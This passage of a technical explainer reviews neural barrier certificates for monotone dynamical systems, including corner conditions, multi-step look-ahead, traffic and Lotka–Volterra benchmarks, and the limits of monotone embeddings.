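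Henzinger and colleagues illustrate the possible saving with a grid that has 100 points per variable. With six variables, the full grid has 10¹² points, but a single path through the state set needs only about 100. The actual saving is smaller because the monitor has to check every state the system might reach, not just the path it takes. The system also goes into use without a proof that it is safe, so its safety depends on a backup that can bring it to a safe state from wherever it is when the monitor gives a warning.

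## Keeping the number of samples down in large systems

The pendulum has only two state variables, and its grid already needed about 48 million boxes. If a third variable with the same range is added and every state must still lie within 0.00016 of a sample, half the diagonal of each box can be at most 0.00016, so its sides can be at most about 0.000185. The grid then needs about 8,500 boxes in each direction, or 6 × 10¹¹ in total. With ten variables it needs about 8 × 10⁴¹ boxes, which no computer can handle.

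Alavi and colleagues avoid the grid for monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable of the next state. Road traffic is a common example, since adding cars to one stretch of road does not normally reduce the number on another a moment later.

### Checking only the corners

In the example f(x) = 0.9x, samples at 0.3 and 0.4 could not rule out a spike between them. If f is known to be monotone, the same samples rule it out without a Lipschitz constant, because every x between 0.3 and 0.4 must have a next state between f(0.3) = 0.27 and f(0.4) = 0.36.

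For several variables, write x ≤ y if no variable of x is larger than the same variable of y. A box with lowest corner a and highest corner b contains the states x with a ≤ x ≤ b. Alavi and colleagues cover X, X₀ and Xᵤ with boxes of any size and require the certificate B and the controller g to be monotone too. For three levels γ ≤ δ < η, the conditions are

- B(b) ≤ γ for every box that covers part of X₀,
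- B(a) ≥ η for every box that covers part of Xᵤ,
- if B(a) ≤ δ, then B(f(b, g(b))) ≤ δ, for every box that covers part of X.

The first two conditions extend to whole boxes because B is monotone. For the third, take any state x with B(x) ≤ δ and a box [a, b] that contains it. Since a ≤ x, B(a) ≤ δ, so the condition gives B(f(b, g(b))) ≤ δ. Since x ≤ b, the next state f(x, g(x)) is at most f(b, g(b)), so B(f(x, g(x))) ≤ δ as well. If the system starts in X₀, B therefore never exceeds δ, while every unsafe state has B ≥ η. If the inputs are disturbances, the highest possible input replaces g(b).

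These conditions require B to stay below a level δ but don't require it to decrease. They therefore avoid the 2023 method's problem at equilibria, where B can stay well below δ. The conditions are difficult to meet in boxes that the level δ passes through. If B is below δ at a box's lowest corner and above it at the highest, a single step from the highest corner has to bring B back below δ.

*Neural Barrier Certificates for Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Nadali and colleagues, 2025) combined neural certificates with monotonicity. *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates* (Nadali, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) used the one-step corner conditions and reported tests on systems with up to 13,000 variables. The 2026 paper builds on both, adding conditions that span several steps and a new kind of network.

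### Why a monotone certificate exists

Alavi and colleagues prove that every safe monotone system has a monotone certificate if the unsafe set is upper-closed, so requiring B to be monotone excludes none of these systems. A set is upper-closed if raising any variable of a state in the set leaves the state in the set. For example, the unsafe set is upper-closed if a state is unsafe whenever any road segment exceeds a certain density.

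When the inputs are disturbances, the proof starts from the set R of all states the system can reach from X₀. The set R′ contains these states and every state below one of them, and B equals γ on R′ and η + 1 everywhere else. This B is monotone because moving down from a state in R′ never leaves R′. The initial states are in R′. No unsafe state is in R′, because the reachable state above it would then be unsafe too. If x is below a reachable state y, the next state of x is below the next state of y, which is also reachable, so the system never leaves R′.

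We can write this B down only if we already know which states the system reaches. The same is true of the certificate that equals 1 wherever the system will eventually become unsafe. The theorem gives no information about how many boxes the corner conditions will need.

### The network and its training

A network is monotone if its weights are non-negative and its activation function never decreases. But with ReLU units it computes only convex functions, so the states with B ≤ δ always form a convex region. The Max-Monotone Network of Alavi and colleagues avoids this restriction by taking the smallest output of several branches. One branch receives only the largest state variable, max(x₁, …, xₙ). Each of the others receives the largest of several weighted sums of the variables, with non-negative weights. Each branch passes the single number it receives through a small monotone network.

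Alavi and colleagues prove that these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on a box. Their construction uses one branch for each point of a grid, so it would be impractically large in high dimensions. The networks in their experiments have three branches.

The training loss adds up the squared violations of the conditions at the corners. Zero loss proves that the certificate is valid, because meeting the conditions at a box's corners is enough to cover every state in the box. For a system with a controller, the same loss trains both the controller network and the certificate network.

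If the loss does not reach zero, the algorithm first tries looking further ahead and then changes the boxes by either shrinking or splitting them. To shrink a box, it starts from the lowest corner and raises one variable at a time until B becomes positive. It then cuts off the part of the box above that value and adds a term to the loss that requires B ≥ η at the cut. Shrinking uses no simulator queries and leaves the number of boxes unchanged. Splitting divides every box in two across its longest side, which doubles the number of boxes in each round.

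### Two road segments

The smallest example of Alavi and colleagues is a road with two segments, whose traffic densities q₁ and q₂ lie between 0 and 50. Cars enter the first segment at a rate of 8.3. A segment with density q can send cars on at a rate of φ(q) = 10(1 − e^(−0.1q)), and the second segment can take in at most σ(q₂) = 10(1 − (q₂/50)³). The flow between them is F = min(φ(q₁), σ(q₂)), and the next state is

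(q₁ + 0.5(8.3 − F), q₂ + 0.5(F − φ(q₂))).

Both densities start at 10 or less, and a state is unsafe if either exceeds 40. Four boxes cover all the states: one for the initial states, one for all states with both densities up to 40, and two for the unsafe states, with lowest corners at (40, 0) and (0, 40).

No monotone certificate can meet the one-step conditions with these boxes. The large safe box has its lowest corner at (0, 0), an initial state, so B ≤ γ there. B must therefore be at most δ at the state that follows (40, 40), which is about (41.7, 37.5). But B ≥ η at the corner (40, 0), and a monotone B must be at least η at the later state too, because it lies above that corner.

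Looking K steps ahead removes the conflict. The conditions require B ≤ γ at the first K states of the run from each initial box's highest corner. They also require that if B ≤ δ at the first K states of the run from a box's lowest corner, then B ≤ δ at the state K steps after the box's highest corner. So K successive states with B ≤ δ are always followed by another. These conditions are k-inductive, but they take a different form from those of Wooding and colleagues.

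With K = 100, one can check the example by hand using B(q) = max(q₁, q₂)/4 and the paper's levels γ = 5, δ = 9.5 and η = 10. From (10, 10), the densities rise towards an equilibrium at about 17.7, so B stays below 4.5. From (40, 40), the first segment's density rises to about 46 before the jam clears. After 100 steps the state is about (19, 21) and B is about 5.3. At the two unsafe corners, B is exactly 10. Alavi and colleagues took 0.05 seconds to train a small network that also depends only on the larger density.

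For a one-step certificate, they split the boxes until training succeeded with 103,000 of them. They attribute the difference to the longer look-ahead, but the way the boxes were split matters at least as much, since six well-chosen boxes are enough for one step. Let B(q) = max(q₁/20, q₂/21) and δ = 0.998. The box from (0, 0) to (20, 21) meets the step condition because its highest corner moves to about (19.83, 20.94), where B is about 0.997. Two more boxes cover the remaining states with densities up to 40. B is 1 at their lowest corners, (20, 0) and (0, 21), so the step condition does not restrict them. The other three are the initial box and the two unsafe boxes.

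### The benchmark results

Alavi and colleagues compared their method with Anand and Zamani's 2023 method and with Fossil 2.0, Edwards, Peruffo and Abate's tool for running the counterexample loop. They tested all three on Lotka–Volterra models, which describe interacting populations. With two populations, all three succeeded. Fossil took 47.5 seconds and used 1,000 samples, Anand and Zamani's method took 85.9 seconds and used a million, and the new method took 5.2 seconds and used 9. With three or more populations, Fossil did not converge within 12 hours, and Anand and Zamani's method either did not converge or ran out of memory. The new method certified a model with 100 populations in 10.1 seconds, using 107 samples.

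It also certified much larger systems:

| System | State variables | Steps ahead (K) | Samples | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic network | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542.2 |
| Oscillator network | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787.1 |
| Lotka–Volterra | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62.3 |
| Ribosome flow | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 14,112.5 |

The comparison with the older methods is uneven. Neither uses monotonicity, and the 2023 method had at most 64 million samples with three, five and ten populations. That allows 400 values per variable with three populations and about six with ten, compared with 1,000 in the two-population test it passed. Fossil's failure with three populations probably has something to do with the test system or the settings, since it usually succeeded on the eight-variable linear system that Kranzlmüller and colleagues used to compare it with their own method. The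 new method ran on a laptop and Fossil on a workstation with more than three times the memory, which should have favoured Fossil, so the hardware does not explain its failure.

All the reported sample counts equal n + 3K + 1, where n is the number of state variables. Probably n of the samples are the lowest corners of the unsafe boxes and most of the others come from three runs of K steps. The unsafe corners need no simulator queries because the condition there involves only B, so the number of queries depends mainly on K, which can itself grow with the system. For the ribosome model, which describes how cells make proteins, Alavi and colleagues used K = 2,500 with 500 variables and K = 5,000 with 1,000 variables, and the time rose from about one hour to almost four.

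They also prove that the number of queries grows at most linearly with n if the number of boxes does not depend on n. None of the large benchmarks meets this assumption. Their unsafe sets contain every state in which at least one variable is above a limit, and covering such a set takes n boxes because a single box for two variables would have its lowest corner at an initial state. The growth is still linear here because each unsafe box adds only one corner. But the theorem bounds the queries only for the algorithm that shrinks boxes, which may stop without a certificate. If a system needs its boxes split instead, the number of boxes can still grow exponentially.

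### How hard the benchmarks are

Monotone systems allow a much shorter proof of safety. Suppose the unsafe set is upper-closed, and a state b is above all initial states, is outside the unsafe set, and has a next state no higher than b. Any state below b then leads to another state below b, so the system is safe.

For the 1,000-segment traffic network, b can be the state in which every density is 10. At the maximum inflow of 7.5, the first segment sends on about 7.55, slightly more than it receives, and every other segment sends on exactly what it receives. No density rises, so b meets the requirement. Its density of 10 also lies between the initial densities, which are at most 5, and the limit of 40. One simulator query is therefore enough to prove what the neural method needed 151,001 samples to prove.

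The oscillator network is just as easy. The coupling pulls each oscillator's phase towards those of its neighbours. The phases start between 0 and π/16 and must not exceed π/8. If all the phases are π/16 and the control input is zero, the coupling has no effect and the state stays the same, so the network is safe without any control.

For any monotone system with an upper-closed unsafe set, the safest controller always applies the lowest allowed input. On a road with a controlled entry, that means closing the on-ramp. Finding a controller is a real problem only if the controller must also meet another goal, such as letting traffic through, but the training loss includes no such goal.

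The shape of the unsafe sets may also explain why the Max-Monotone Network outperformed two older kinds of monotone network. On the traffic network and the Lotka–Volterra model with 2,000 populations, the older kinds produced no certificate within 12 hours, while the Max-Monotone Network succeeded. In both systems, a state is unsafe exactly when its largest variable is above a limit, and one branch of the Max-Monotone Network receives that variable. A limit on the total number of cars would be a harder test.

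The benchmarks show that the training works with thousands of variables, but not that it can solve a monotone problem for which no simpler proof is available.

### Systems that are not monotone

Alavi and colleagues show from the equations that all the benchmarks are monotone. For an unknown system they assume monotonicity, arguing that engineers often know from the physics that more of one quantity never leads to less of another. No finite number of queries can confirm this assumption, though two can disprove it. It can fail even for traffic. At a fork, a queue for one exit can hold back cars heading for the other, so more cars on one road mean fewer on the next.

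The pendulum shows another limitation. It is monotone without its controller, because raising the angle, the speed or the torque never lowers the next angle or speed. But to keep it upright, the torque has to fall as the angle rises, so the controller cannot be monotone. Falling to either side is also unsafe, so the unsafe set is not upper-closed.

Alavi and colleagues reply that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, so assuming monotonicity loses little generality. The standard embedding replaces each variable with a lower and an upper bound, which together describe a box containing the state. Each new upper bound is computed from the upper bounds of the variables that raise the result and the lower bounds of those that lower it. The embedding can then handle limits on both sides, because a wider box is always worse.

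If the direction of each influence is fixed and known, computing the new bounds takes at most 2n simulator queries. Otherwise, it requires the highest and lowest values of f over a whole box, and finitely many queries cannot bound these without further knowledge, such as a Lipschitz constant. One reason for using monotonicity was to avoid needing that constant.

The embedding can fail for a safe system even when the equations are known. For example, a system might rotate the point (x₁, x₂) by 45 degrees in each step and move it 10 percent closer to the origin, so the point never gets further from the origin than it started. But the box around a rotated square is larger than the square, so the bounds grow by about 27 percent in each step and eventually exceed any limit. The embedding therefore extends the method to some other systems, but far from all.

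*Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) instead divides the system into parts that are each monotone, although the whole need not be. If one part inhibits another, the second part receives the signal with its sign reversed, which makes it monotone in that signal. Any system in which each influence has a fixed sign can be written this way. The method requires knowing the connections between the parts and their signs, but not the parts' equations.

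Each part of the system has its own monotone certificate Bᵢ, trained only at the corners of boxes for its own state and the signals it receives. Bᵢ can rise by an amount that depends on these signals. An inequality on the matrix of connections ensures that these amounts never sum to more than zero, so the sum of all the Bᵢ is a certificate for the whole system.

They test this on a ring of genes in which each gene activates the next, except that the last inhibits the first. Going from 5 genes to 50 increased the number of samples from 310 to 3,100 and the time from 0.4 to 15 minutes. The safety property is weak, though, because a state counts as unsafe only if every gene's level is at least 0.8. With 50 genes, the proof does not rule out 49 of them exceeding 0.8.

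*Trajectory-based Barrier Certificates for Monotone Systems* (Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2025) avoids the need for a simulator by building certificates from recorded runs, which need not be safe themselves. The method builds on comparisons between runs. In a monotone system with no disturbances, for example, a run that starts below a recorded one stays below it forever. Using recorded runs suits real machines, which engineers can observe but cannot start from any state they like.

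*Trajectory-based Safety of Monotone Systems* (Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) extends the method to controllers and disturbances. With disturbances, the method again requires Lipschitz constants. Two runs from the same state can differ after t steps by up to a constant times 1 + L_x + … + L_x^(t−1), where L_x is the Lipschitz constant of f in the state. If L_x is below 1, this sum stays bounded as t grows. With L_x = 1.1, the value for the pendulum, the sum exceeds 1,000 after 50 steps, and the recorded run is then little help in predicting where another run might be.
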